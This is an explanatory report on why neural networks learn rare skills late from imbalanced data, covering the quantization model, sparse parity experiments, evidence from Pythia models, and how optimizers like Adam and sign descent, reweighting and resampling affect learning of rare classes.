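# How neural networks learn rare skills from imbalanced data, and what rebalancing does

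## What makes a skill rare, and how its learning is measured

Training data for neural networks is uneven. A large collection of web text contains millions of sentences that require ordinary grammar, far fewer that require long division, and perhaps a handful that mention a particular village doctor. Networks usually learn frequent material first and rare material late, or not at all. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether rebalancing the data is a good solution.

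A skill is the ability to do one identifiable sub-task, such as one arithmetic operation or recalling the facts about one person. This report follows *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) in using "skill" and "task" interchangeably. Task frequency is the share of training examples that require a given skill. For language models, one can also count it in tokens, the words and word pieces that these models read and write.

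### Loss, gradients and optimizers

Training adjusts a network's parameters, which are just numbers, so as to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is high wherever it gave the true next token a low probability. If each example calls on exactly one skill, one can sort the examples by skill and write the average loss as

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + …

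where pₖ is the frequency of the k-th skill and ℓₖ is the mean loss on the examples that need it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, build a theory of learning on this sum. The one-skill-per-example assumption is an idealization, and they treat it as one: when they compared language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills.

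The gradient lists how quickly the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Since the loss is a weighted sum over skills, the gradient is too, and skill k contributes its own gradient multiplied by pₖ. Other things equal, a skill that is a thousand times rarer contributes a thousandth as much to the gradient.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A parameter with a small but steady gradient therefore still changes by a useful amount at each step.

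### Head, tail and power law

In a power law, the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(-s), where s is the frequency exponent. A larger s means that frequency falls faster as k increases. With 1,000 skills and s = 1, a million examples include about 134,000 of the most common skill and 134 of the rarest, and the 24 most common skills make up half the data. Experiments also use steeper power laws. Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks with s = 1.4, which makes the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

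The few most frequent skills are the head and the many rare ones are the tail. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey of work on image recognition, uses the same words for classes with massive training data and classes with little. There is no fixed border between head and tail. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) counts as frequent the top tasks whose shares add up to 80%. In one experiment with 32 tasks, three were frequent by this rule. The same rule would put about 224 of the 1,000 skills above into the head.

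A tail can be large in total even when each part of it is tiny, and *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its definition of long-tailed data. In the example, each of the 900 skills beyond the hundredth makes up less than 0.14% of the data, but together they make up 31%. In a two-class problem with a 99-to-1 split, by contrast, the minority class hardly affects the average loss.

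### Four things called imbalance

Papers on "imbalanced data" often measure different things. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studies imbalance in the outputs, where some next tokens are much more common than others, roughly as Zipf's law (s = 1) predicts for words. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies imbalance in facts, using invented biographies in which some people appear more often than others. Michaud and colleagues study imbalance across tasks.

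Training data can also be uneven across sources. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of language models whose training tokens are over 95% web data and less than 0.1% Wikipedia. A source's mixing ratio is its share of the training tokens.

Data can have one of these imbalances without the others. In the 500-subtask experiment, each input is a string of bits, and each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The answers split evenly between yes and no, so the outputs are balanced even though the subtask frequencies are extremely skewed. A result about rare tokens therefore doesn't necessarily hold for rare tasks.

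They also differ in how easy they are to count. Token frequencies can be tallied directly, and whoever assembles the data knows the mixing ratios. Tasks are harder to count because, as Huang and colleagues note, the same task takes many surface forms in natural text. To get around this, they invented tasks unlikely to occur in ordinary text, such as comparison or modular addition over 100 arbitrarily chosen tokens, and inserted them into the training data at rates from about a thousand instances per batch down to one every ten batches. Much of the cleanest evidence about rare skills comes from artificial tasks like these, whose frequencies are known exactly but which are less realistic than natural ones.

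### Rarity, difficulty and dependence

A network can learn one skill later than another because it is harder, even when both are equally common in the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a small network on arithmetic expressions of length one to ten, with every length equally common. The network mastered the shortest expressions first and the longest last.

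In natural text, specialized patterns tend to be both rarer and more intricate, so a correlation between rarity and late learning doesn't show that rarity caused the delay. When the same researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, it learned frequent tokens earlier on average than infrequent ones. It also learned tokens that need only a short context earlier than tokens that need a long one, and general web text earlier than code.

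A skill can also be learned late because it uses other skills as parts. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and the network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, so learning time did not grow in proportion to rarity. They then found a similar sequence with three equally frequent tasks, where the answer to the third combines the answers to the other two.

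In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for dependence between skills in released language models, using copies saved at different points in training. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which needs both the -ing form and capital letters. Composites usually emerged no earlier than their parts (54 of 76 cases), but 19 emerged before one part and three before both.

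Learning one skill can also help a network learn another that doesn't logically require it. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) reports that a model got better at the ones digit of a sum when it trained on the tens digit at the same time, though the ones digit requires no information from the tens. Researchers have to find such links by experiment. The links matter in practice because extra examples of a skill may help little if the network hasn't yet learned another skill it depends on.

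### What the average hides

The average loss carries almost no information about any single tail skill. When Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on each of their 500 subtasks separately, each curve stayed nearly flat (a plateau) and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average fell smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern for individual tokens in large language models. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that such breakthroughs occur throughout training and go unnoticed because the loss combines all variation into one number.

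The choice of test set decides how much of this is visible. A test on the training distribution weights each skill by its frequency, as the loss does. A test on the uniform distribution gives every skill the same weight. Suppose a model has mastered the head of the 1,000-skill example perfectly and fails every time on the rest:

| Skills the model lacks | Score on the training distribution | Score on the uniform distribution |
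|---|---|---|
| the rarest 100 | 98.6% | 90% |
| the rarest 500 | 90.7% | 50% |
| the rarest 900 | 69.3% | 10% |

Which score to use depends on what the model is for. The frequency-weighted score predicts how often the model will be right when questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data, while the uniform score is the relevant one if the model should be able to do everything on the list. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) train some models on power-law data and others on uniform data, then test both on uniform data, so the power-law models are not tested on the distribution they were trained on. Comparisons of balanced and unbalanced training are hard to interpret when they don't state the test distribution.

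Measuring learning also requires a rule for when a skill counts as learned. Liu, Sun and colleagues tried one rule that picks the first checkpoint to pass a fixed accuracy, and another that picks the first to reach a set fraction of that model's own best accuracy. Under the fixed rule, different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. The agreement was substantially lower under the relative rule. They guess that this is because a weak model can reach the set fraction of its own low best accuracy early in training while still being bad at the task.

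Zucchet and colleagues calculate a baseline, the loss of an ideal model that predicts birthplaces only from how common each one is in the population. Any model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals. They also test each person's facts in sentence patterns that never appeared with that person in training, so a model can't score well by repeating memorized sentences.

### Late or never

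If a training run stops in the middle of a plateau, it produces the same measurement as a run that would never have succeeded. A network can also make progress while its curve is flat. In the biography experiments, accuracy stayed near zero throughout the plateau while the network built the internal mechanisms it later used for recall.

Huang and colleagues define the difference between learning late and never learning. They compare a small model with a large one that reaches a lower loss, each trained on the amount of data that best suits its size. If the small model could match that loss given unlimited data, the gap is "learnable via data scaling", and the small model is only late. If its loss would stay higher even with unlimited data, the gap is "learnable via model scaling", and a model of that size will never close it. This second limit is on what training finds, since their small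 models could represent each rare task if trained on it alone but failed to learn it from the mixture.

Huang and colleagues ran their toy models up to ten times longer and saw no further improvement. Gu and colleagues kept training a 70-million-parameter model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy on them was still near zero. They also found that as the mixing ratio r shrinks, the required training grows at first in proportion to 1/r, then exponentially or faster. Saying that a model "never" learns a skill therefore often means that it doesn't learn it within a practical amount of training, and the experiments can't rule out success with more.

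### Reweighting, resampling and curricula

Reweighting multiplies the loss on some examples by a factor without changing how often they are drawn. Resampling draws some examples more or less often than they occur in the data. The two are equivalent on average, because multiplying the loss on skill k by qₖ/pₖ gives the same expected gradient as drawing that skill with frequency qₖ instead of pₖ, its frequency in the data.

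Resampling and reweighting affect training differently. To make a million draws uniform over the 1,000 skills, resampling must draw each skill 1,000 times. The rarest skill has only 134 examples, so each must appear seven or eight times, while more than 99% of the most common skill's examples go unused. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) identifies the risks as overfitting to the repeated examples and losing useful information from the discarded ones. Reweighting neither repeats nor discards examples, but rare examples then appear seldom and have a very large weight in the loss. *No One Left Behind* (2023) identifies the main drawback of reweighting as a loss that is hard to optimize. Both methods also change the objective, since the network no longer minimizes the average loss on the original data.

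A curriculum is a planned change in the data during training, for instance from a skewed mixture to a flatter one.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why networks learn rare skills more slowly than common ones, and more than one may be true. First, networks learn skills in order of how much each reduces the average loss, so frequent ones come first. Second, rare skills contribute small gradients, so plain gradient descent makes slow progress on them. Third, a model with limited capacity to store what it learns fills that capacity with common skills. Fourth, updates for common tasks overwrite what the network learned from a rare example before the next rare example appears, an effect called interference.

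There are three broad ways to handle imbalanced data. The first is to give rare data more weight, by reweighting or resampling. The second is to keep the data uneven, because on some tasks common skills help a network learn the rare ones. The third is to change the mixture during training, so that the network gets uneven data at one stage and more balanced data at another.

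## The view that frequency sets the order of learning

The simplest explanation for why networks learn rare skills late is that they first learn whatever lowers their average loss most, and common skills lower it most. In this view, a network learns skills in order from most to least frequent until it runs out of parameters, data or training time. The view comes from the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, who wanted to explain how the average loss of language models can fall smoothly as they grow even though some abilities appear abruptly at a particular size.

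### The quantization model

The model makes three assumptions. First, prediction breaks down into indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Second, some quanta lower the average loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Third, the frequencies with which examples require the quanta follow a power law. The exponent of this power law, s, equals α + 1, where α turns out to be the power with which loss falls as the network grows.

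The derivation is short. The k-th most common skill has frequency pₖ = k^(-s)/ζ(s), where ζ(s) is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. Suppose that learning any skill lowers the loss from b to a on the examples that need it. A network with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(-α) / (α ζ(α + 1))

The sum in brackets is the share of examples that need a skill the network lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives the expression on the right, so the part of the loss that learning can remove shrinks as n^(-α). For s = 1.4, a network with 10 skills lacks the one it needs for about 31% of examples. That share falls to 13% with 100 skills and 5% with 1,000.

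Frequency determines the order here only because every skill reduces the loss by the same amount on each example that uses it. If a rare skill reduced the loss far more than a common one, the rare skill would be more useful and should be learned first. Michaud and colleagues also try a version in which the network starts with a higher loss on rarer material, and they get nearly the same power law, with a logarithmic correction.

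### Why rare skills come late

The number of skills a network learns depends on which resource is limited. If parameters are the limit and every skill takes up the same number of them, a network with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N, and the loss falls as N^(-α).

When data is the limit, the model assumes that a network can learn a skill only if the training set contains at least τ examples of it. A set of D examples contains about D × pₖ examples of skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn is the skill n for which D × pₙ = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/s). The loss then falls as D^(-α/(α+1)), more slowly than it does with parameters.

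When training time is the limiting factor, Michaud and colleagues suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a skill may be proportional to 1/pₖ, reasoning that learning times may follow a power law if gradient sizes do. Under this assumption, the model gives the same exponent for steps as for data, α/(α+1).

With s = 1.4, the 10th skill is about 25 times rarer than the first (10^1.4), so it takes about 25 times as many steps to learn. The 100th takes about 630 times as many. Given the threshold, the amount of data needed grows by the same factors. If a training set of 1,000 examples is just enough for the most common skill, the 100th needs about 630,000.

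A network that lacks a rare skill because it has taken too few steps can still learn it with more training. But when the training set has too few examples of the skill, further passes over the same set don't help, at least if the threshold is real. In Marcus Hutter's 2021 model, the closest predecessor, the threshold was a single example.

The original model treats parameters and data as separate limits, although in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a formula in which the number of skills learned depends on both model size and the amount of unique data. Under this formula, a larger model helps less when unique data is scarce. The quantization model doesn't determine what happens between the two limits, so the formula interpolates smoothly between them.

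### Multitask sparse parity

To check that networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task with known skills and known frequencies. Each input consists of control bits, which indicate which subtask to do, and task bits, which are a random string. Each subtask has its own fixed set of positions in that string. The answer is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

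A small version of the task might have three subtasks and six task bits. Subtask 2 uses positions 1, 4 and 6, and subtask 3 uses positions 2, 3 and 5. In the input 010 110100, the control bits select subtask 2. Positions 1, 4 and 6 hold 1, 1 and 0. The number of ones is even, so the answer is 0. In the input 001 110100, the task bits are the same but the control bits select subtask 3. Positions 2, 3 and 5 hold 1, 0 and 0. The number of ones is odd, so the answer is 1.

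The network has to learn from examples which three bits determine the parity. Finding only two of them doesn't improve its accuracy, because the third flips the answer half the time. Parity therefore fits a theory of all-or-nothing skills, perhaps better than most tasks do.

The main experiment used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three positions per subtask, with s = 1.4. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 examples. In separate runs, the researchers limited the training set to between 10,000 and 5 million examples and let the network pass over it repeatedly.

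The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, forming a reversed S. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and larger networks and those trained on more data learned more of them. Each subtask had a rough minimum network or training set size below which the network failed to learn it. The pattern was noisier for network size than for training set size, possibly because the random starting parameters affect which subtasks a small network learns.

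The timing matched the theory less closely, with learning time scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 rather than −1. At that rate, the 10th subtask takes about 14 times as long to learn as the first, instead of 25, and the 100th takes about 185 times as long, instead of 630. The loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, so the faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of the gap.

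### A version with an exact solution

The quantization model assumes that skills are learned abruptly and that when a skill is learned depends on its frequency. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived both properties from gradient descent, using a model simple enough to solve.

Their model starts with a ready-made function for each parity skill and only has to learn how strongly to use it. The strength is a product of two parameters, aₖbₖ, which imitates two layers of a network. The gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other one. When both are small, both grow slowly, and as either grows it speeds up the other. In the limit of very small steps, the strength of skill k, as a fraction of its final value, is

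uₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/u₀ − 1) e^(−c pₖ t))

where u₀ is the starting fraction and c is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the size of the target.

In the formula, frequency only multiplies time. If all skills start from the same fraction of full strength, they follow the same S-shaped curve, and halving a skill's frequency doubles the time it takes to learn. The formula also explains the plateau. If a skill starts at 0.1% of full strength, just over half of the time it needs to reach 90% passes before it reaches 10%.

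Nam and colleagues then tested the formula on real two-layer networks that learned five parity skills. They fitted one parameter to a network trained on a single skill. With that parameter fixed, the formula predicted when the other skills would appear as training time, data or width increased. The prediction for training time also worked for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

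This is good evidence that frequency can determine when skills are learned if the skills are equally hard and unrelated. It can't show that real skills meet these conditions. Each skill in the solvable model has its own parameters and examples, so the equations separate and no skill can help or hinder another. The ready-made functions also leave out how a skill is discovered, which is why the researchers needed the fitted parameter.

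### The evidence from Pythia

Nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They measured the loss of seven models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model, which didn't fit the trend. If the quantization model is right, the frequencies of skills in the training text should follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.08.

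"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to check this by finding the skills. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, those tokens should have similar gradients, so the paper took 10,000 tokens that its smallest model predicted well and grouped them by gradient. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, though the correct next token varied. The group sizes fell with rank roughly as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.24.

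They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so 1.24 is compatible with 1.08 but also with a wide range of other values. The same method applied to sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, gave about 1.1. The sample also excluded skills that only larger models have, because it contained only tokens that a very small model already predicted well.

Per-token losses pose a more basic difficulty. If each token depended on one all-or-nothing skill, losses should cluster around two values, depending on whether the model has learned the skill. They cluster this way in sparse parity but not in Pythia. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to tokens that draw on several skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

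Kangaslahti and colleagues offer some support for the several-skills reading. Their method splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from different directions of movement in parameter space. In a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying. In the best group, 51% of tokens involved a carry. Grouping them after the split raised that share to 97%. The method also found sudden drops beneath smooth loss curves in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. So, at least in small models, a smooth loss curve for a token can hide separate breakthroughs.

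None of this tests the order of learning. The Pythia analysis compares group sizes with a loss exponent, and even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model learned the bigger groups first.

### Skills that build on other skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, which Michaud and colleagues list among its limitations. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) keep the framework but drop that assumption. They derive a learning time proportional to κ/p, where p is again the frequency of a skill and κ is its difficulty given what the network can already do.

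Their example is a network that has to compute x to the eighth power. Even if every training example requires this, learning it directly may be much harder than learning to square a number and then doing so three times in a row. Once the network can square, κ for the eighth power drops.

In the first experiment, a network trained on 64 parity tasks of equal complexity that didn't depend on each other. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. That is strong, but the order of learning didn't match the order of frequency perfectly, even in conditions close to ideal for the frequency view.

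They then linked the tasks, so that the answer to each "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with a parity of its own. When child tasks were only 1.1 times as common as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, the network learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parents. Frequency therefore affected both the order of learning and whether the network built one skill out of another. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested the theory on natural language.

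Dependence can also arise between tasks that share no content. Liu, Liu and colleagues observed it between two unrelated parity tasks and call it the Domino effect.

### Hierarchy and context length

Another objection concerns what can be inferred about skills from the power law in the loss. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied data from artificial grammars. These grammars generate text by repeatedly replacing symbols. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", another might replace "noun phrase" with "article" and "noun", and so on until only words remain. They made the probabilities of the rules at one level of the hierarchy follow a power law and kept the rules at every other level equally likely.

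When a network has to identify the symbol at the top of the hierarchy from the finished string, frequency affects learning much as it does in the quantization model. The number of examples the network needs to learn a rule is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency. With enough data, the error falls as a power law in the number of examples, with the same exponent as before, α/(α+1).

In next-token prediction, by contrast, rule frequencies change the details of the learning curve but not its large-scale exponent, which depends on the shape of the hierarchy. The network first uses tokens close to the one it has to predict. More distant tokens have a weaker statistical connection to the answer, so the network needs more data to detect it. The power law arises because the range of context the network can use grows gradually with more data.

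A network could still learn frequent rules before rare ones in this setting, but a power-law loss would not show that skill frequencies follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues relied on that inference to get an exponent of 1.08 for Pythia. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies the context explanation to real text. It uses measured properties of the language, including how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, to predict how fast loss falls as training data grows.

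### Learning features in parallel

A third challenge is to the idea that networks learn things one after another at all. Language models represent far more features of their input than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so features have to share directions and interfere with each other. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared learning with and without superposition in a toy model with 1,024 features whose frequencies followed a power law.

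When every feature had its own dimension, the network learned the features in sequence, the most frequent first. If all features matter equally to the output, the exponent for training time is then (s − 1)/s, which equals α/(α+1) in the quantization model. When the researchers used superposition, representing the features in fewer dimensions than there were features, the losses on different features fell together and the exponent was about 1 whatever the value of s. Without superposition, the exponent for s = 1.1 is 0.09.

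If this carried over to language models, frequency would matter much less for order than the quantization model implies. It may not carry over, because the compression in the toy model is random and fixed, whereas a language model learns its own. Each feature in the toy model also needs only the right scaling, so the network doesn't have to discover anything like a parity rule. Finally, Chen and colleagues found the exponent of 1 experimentally but could not derive it.

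In a real training run, the model also doesn't appear to learn tokens in parallel. Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the learning time. The midpoints were spread across the whole of training, with progressively fewer as training went on. The average drop had almost the same shape in web text, mathematics, code and other kinds of data. The fit captures only the largest drop for each token, so it would miss smaller simultaneous gains. Even so, the staggered timing is hard to reconcile with purely parallel learning.

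### How well frequency predicts the order in language models

Frequency predicts the order of learning best for single words, which are easy to count. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared how often words appear with when models learned them. The fit was closest in a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, where frequency accounted for 94% of the variation in learning time.

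For tokens in context, the relationship between frequency and order of learning holds on average. In the large training run of Wang, Yang and colleagues, it held across the whole range of token frequencies, with mild fluctuations. The trend for context length continued even among tokens that need more than 256 tokens of context, which fits the grammar results. But the plots show frequency and context length separately, so they don't show how much either contributes when the other is held fixed.

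Facts are a harder test. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used counts of single tokens, pairs and triples in the training text to predict how three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters would learn facts. On new facts, the counts explained 78 to 79% of the variation in how strongly the models favored the right answer during training. They were less successful at predicting when the models would learn each fact, with errors of 0.77 to 0.96 on a logarithmic time scale. Guessing the same time for every fact gave errors of 0.98 to 2.20.

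The best predictor also changed during training in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models, from single-token counts at first to counts of token pairs and triples by the end. How often an answer appears in the right context therefore becomes more informative than how often it appears at all. "Frequency" is less clearly defined here than in sparse parity, where each example belongs to one subtask.

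Evidence about skills themselves is limited. Liu, Sun and colleagues followed 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of released models. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, with multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. The study didn't measure how often the training data called on each task, but it did compare two 7-billion-parameter models trained on different data: Amber, trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. The orders in which the two models learned the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.87. If frequency alone determined the order, such a large change in the data would probably have changed it more, though the tasks may have been similarly common in both mixtures.

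Measuring how often text calls on a skill is difficult. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests whether frequency predicts when models become able to apply a criterion such as "concise wording and clarity" from its name alone. It counts the words of the name in Dolma, an open collection of text that stands in for the models' actual training data. These counts track the words rather than the concept, since people can write a great deal about clarity without using the word.

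That problem affects any attempt to rank natural skills by frequency, so Huang and colleagues injected invented tasks into the training data of OLMo models at known rates.

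## The view that rare skills lag because their gradients are small

The quantization model assumes that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency, because rare skills contribute small gradients. If small gradients cause the lag, an optimizer whose step size doesn't depend on gradient size should shorten the lag. Several groups have tested this by changing only the optimizer.

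### One parameter per class

Kunstner and colleagues start with a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Each class k has a single parameter wₖ, whose correct value is zero, and a loss of wₖ²/2. On its own, any of these losses would reach its minimum in one step of gradient descent with step size 1. Training minimizes their average, weighted by the class frequencies pₖ. The gradient for wₖ is then pₖwₖ, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − pₖ. After t steps,

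wₖ(t) = (1 − pₖ)^t wₖ(0)

Suppose three classes have frequencies 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The error on the most common class falls to a tenth of its starting value in one step. The second class takes about 24 steps and the rarest about 229.

A larger step size speeds up learning on the rare class, but all the classes share one step size, and the most common class limits how large it can be. With step size η, each step multiplies the error on class k by 1 − ηpₖ. Once η exceeds about 2.2, this factor is below −1 for the most common class, so its error flips sign and grows at every step. Just under that limit, the rarest class still needs more than 100 steps. A step size of 100 would correct the rarest class in one step, but it would multiply the size of the most common class's error by 89 at each step.

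Sign descent moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Multiplying a gradient by 0.9 or 0.01 doesn't change its sign, so a class's frequency no longer affects the step. If all three parameters start at 1 and move by 0.01 per step, each class reaches a tenth of its starting error in 90 steps. This is much slower than gradient descent for the common class and about two and a half times faster for the rarest. With a fixed step, the parameters can oscillate around zero, so the advantage is mainly early in training. Adam also largely cancels the size of the gradient, and researchers often study sign descent as a simpler stand-in for it.

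Kunstner and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. In their setting, all examples of a class have the same input, and each class has its own coordinate. With very small steps, the loss on class k under gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/(pₖt), where pₖ is the class's share of the data and t is training time, so a class 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Sign descent reduces the loss exponentially, at the same rate for every class.

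They also explain why dividing by the size of the gradient can be safe. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, and high curvature makes large steps unstable. If the classifier gives the right class a probability of q, the gradient for class k is roughly proportional to (1 − q)pₖ and the curvature to q(1 − q)pₖ. A rare class therefore has a small gradient, but its curvature is also small, so large steps can be stable. This relationship is absent at the start of training, when the curvature is the same for every class, and appears as the model begins to assign examples to the right classes.

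### Tests on text and images

The researchers then trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarer groups, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. Adam made progress on all ten. The pattern was the same on held-out text, so Adam's advantage on rare tokens did not come only from memorizing the training data.

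Text differs from images in many ways besides imbalance, so they also made image data imbalanced. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per digit, and added 10,240 new classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a small barcode in the corner. The ten original classes and the new classes each made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. To check that the barcodes weren't just hard to read, they trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common. Both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps.

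ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave similar results. SGD and Adam performed about equally well on a balanced subset. On an imbalanced subset of nearly the same size, where the k-th most common class had frequency proportional to 1/k, SGD fell behind Adam on the rarer classes. The pattern held for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

Sampling noise isn't necessary for the lag, though it may contribute, since most of SGD's batches contain no examples of a given rare class. In the MNIST experiment, and in others with small transformers and linear models, gradient descent was slow on rare classes even when every update used the entire dataset. Kunstner and colleagues didn't measure whether sampling noise makes the lag worse.

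They also compared sign descent with normalized gradient descent, which rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length but keeps its direction. Normalizing helped, but it closed less of the gap between common and rare classes than sign descent did. Sign descent and Adam performed similarly. The relative sizes of the gradient's components seem to matter more than its overall size, as the weighted quadratic predicts.

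If small gradients are the problem, giving rare classes more weight in the loss should help SGD. Weighting each class by 1/√pₖ, where pₖ is the class's frequency, helped on all four problems tested, though it caused occasional spikes in the loss. With these weights, a class 10,000 times rarer than another contributes 100 times less to the gradient, instead of 10,000 times less. Weighting by 1/pₖ removes the difference. This worked well on MNIST and a linear model but could do worse than plain SGD on ImageNet and a small language model, because the weighted loss is a different objective.

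Combining the weights with Adam gave no improvement over Adam alone. This fits the explanation, since Adam already compensates for much of the difference in gradient size. It also suggests that results about reweighting with SGD may not carry over to language models trained with Adam.

### When imbalance doesn't slow gradient descent

Imbalance alone does not slow gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues point out that if all inputs are at right angles to each other, the network learns each example independently, at a speed that doesn't depend on its class. Common classes normally have an advantage because their examples resemble each other, so learning one helps with the rest.

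They demonstrated this with a linear model and random inputs. Gradient descent learned rare classes as quickly as common ones when the inputs were centered on zero, which makes them nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions. When they shifted the inputs to have an average of one, the model learned rare classes more slowly than common ones. Language models are probably more like the second case, because transformers' internal representations of different tokens tend to point in similar directions.

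The lag also shrinks if training continues long enough. In a small linear model, gradient descent eventually fitted every class, although the loss on the rarest class fell below its starting value only after 1,000 steps. Small gradients therefore better explain why a network learns rare classes late than why it would never learn them.

The lag also depends on how steeply frequency falls. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyzes a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law (s = 1), the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. With sign descent, it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, which Kunstner and Bach estimate makes sign descent 100 times faster at typical vocabulary sizes.

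When s is above 1, the comparison reverses, because the number of steps gradient descent needs no longer depends on vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs still does. The quantization model is in this range, because its s is always α + 1. The comparison concerns the average loss, and with a steep power law a few common words account for most of that loss, so gradient descent can reduce it without learning rare skills well.

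### When skills share parameters

In the weighted quadratic, each class has its own parameter. Liu, Liu and colleagues used three models, each simpler than the last, to study what happens when skills share parameters.

The Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in the space of all the network's parameters, and moving the parameters along that direction improves the skill. If pᵢ is the frequency of skill i and uᵢ is the part of it that remains unlearned, the loss is the sum of pᵢuᵢ² over all skills. One simulation used 1,000 parameters and two skills whose directions were at right angles. With SGD, the rare skill's learning time grew roughly as 1/frequency. With sign descent, it leveled off at about twice the common skill's learning time. With Adam, it kept growing, but more slowly than 1/frequency.

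Sign descent delays a rare skill when a much more common skill determines the sign of nearly every update. Each parameter's gradient is the sum of the two skills' contributions, and the common skill's contribution is larger for nearly every parameter. The rare skill therefore has almost no effect on the updates until the network has nearly mastered the common one. Then the rare skill determines the signs, and the network learns it at full speed. Liu and colleagues propose this explanation for the Domino effect, in which a network starts to progress rapidly on one task just as it finishes another.

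A smaller example, with four losses weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, shows why sharing parameters matters. When each loss had its own parameter, sign descent reduced all four at the same pace. After a rotation that made every parameter affect every loss, sign descent reduced them one after another. The rotation made no difference to SGD.

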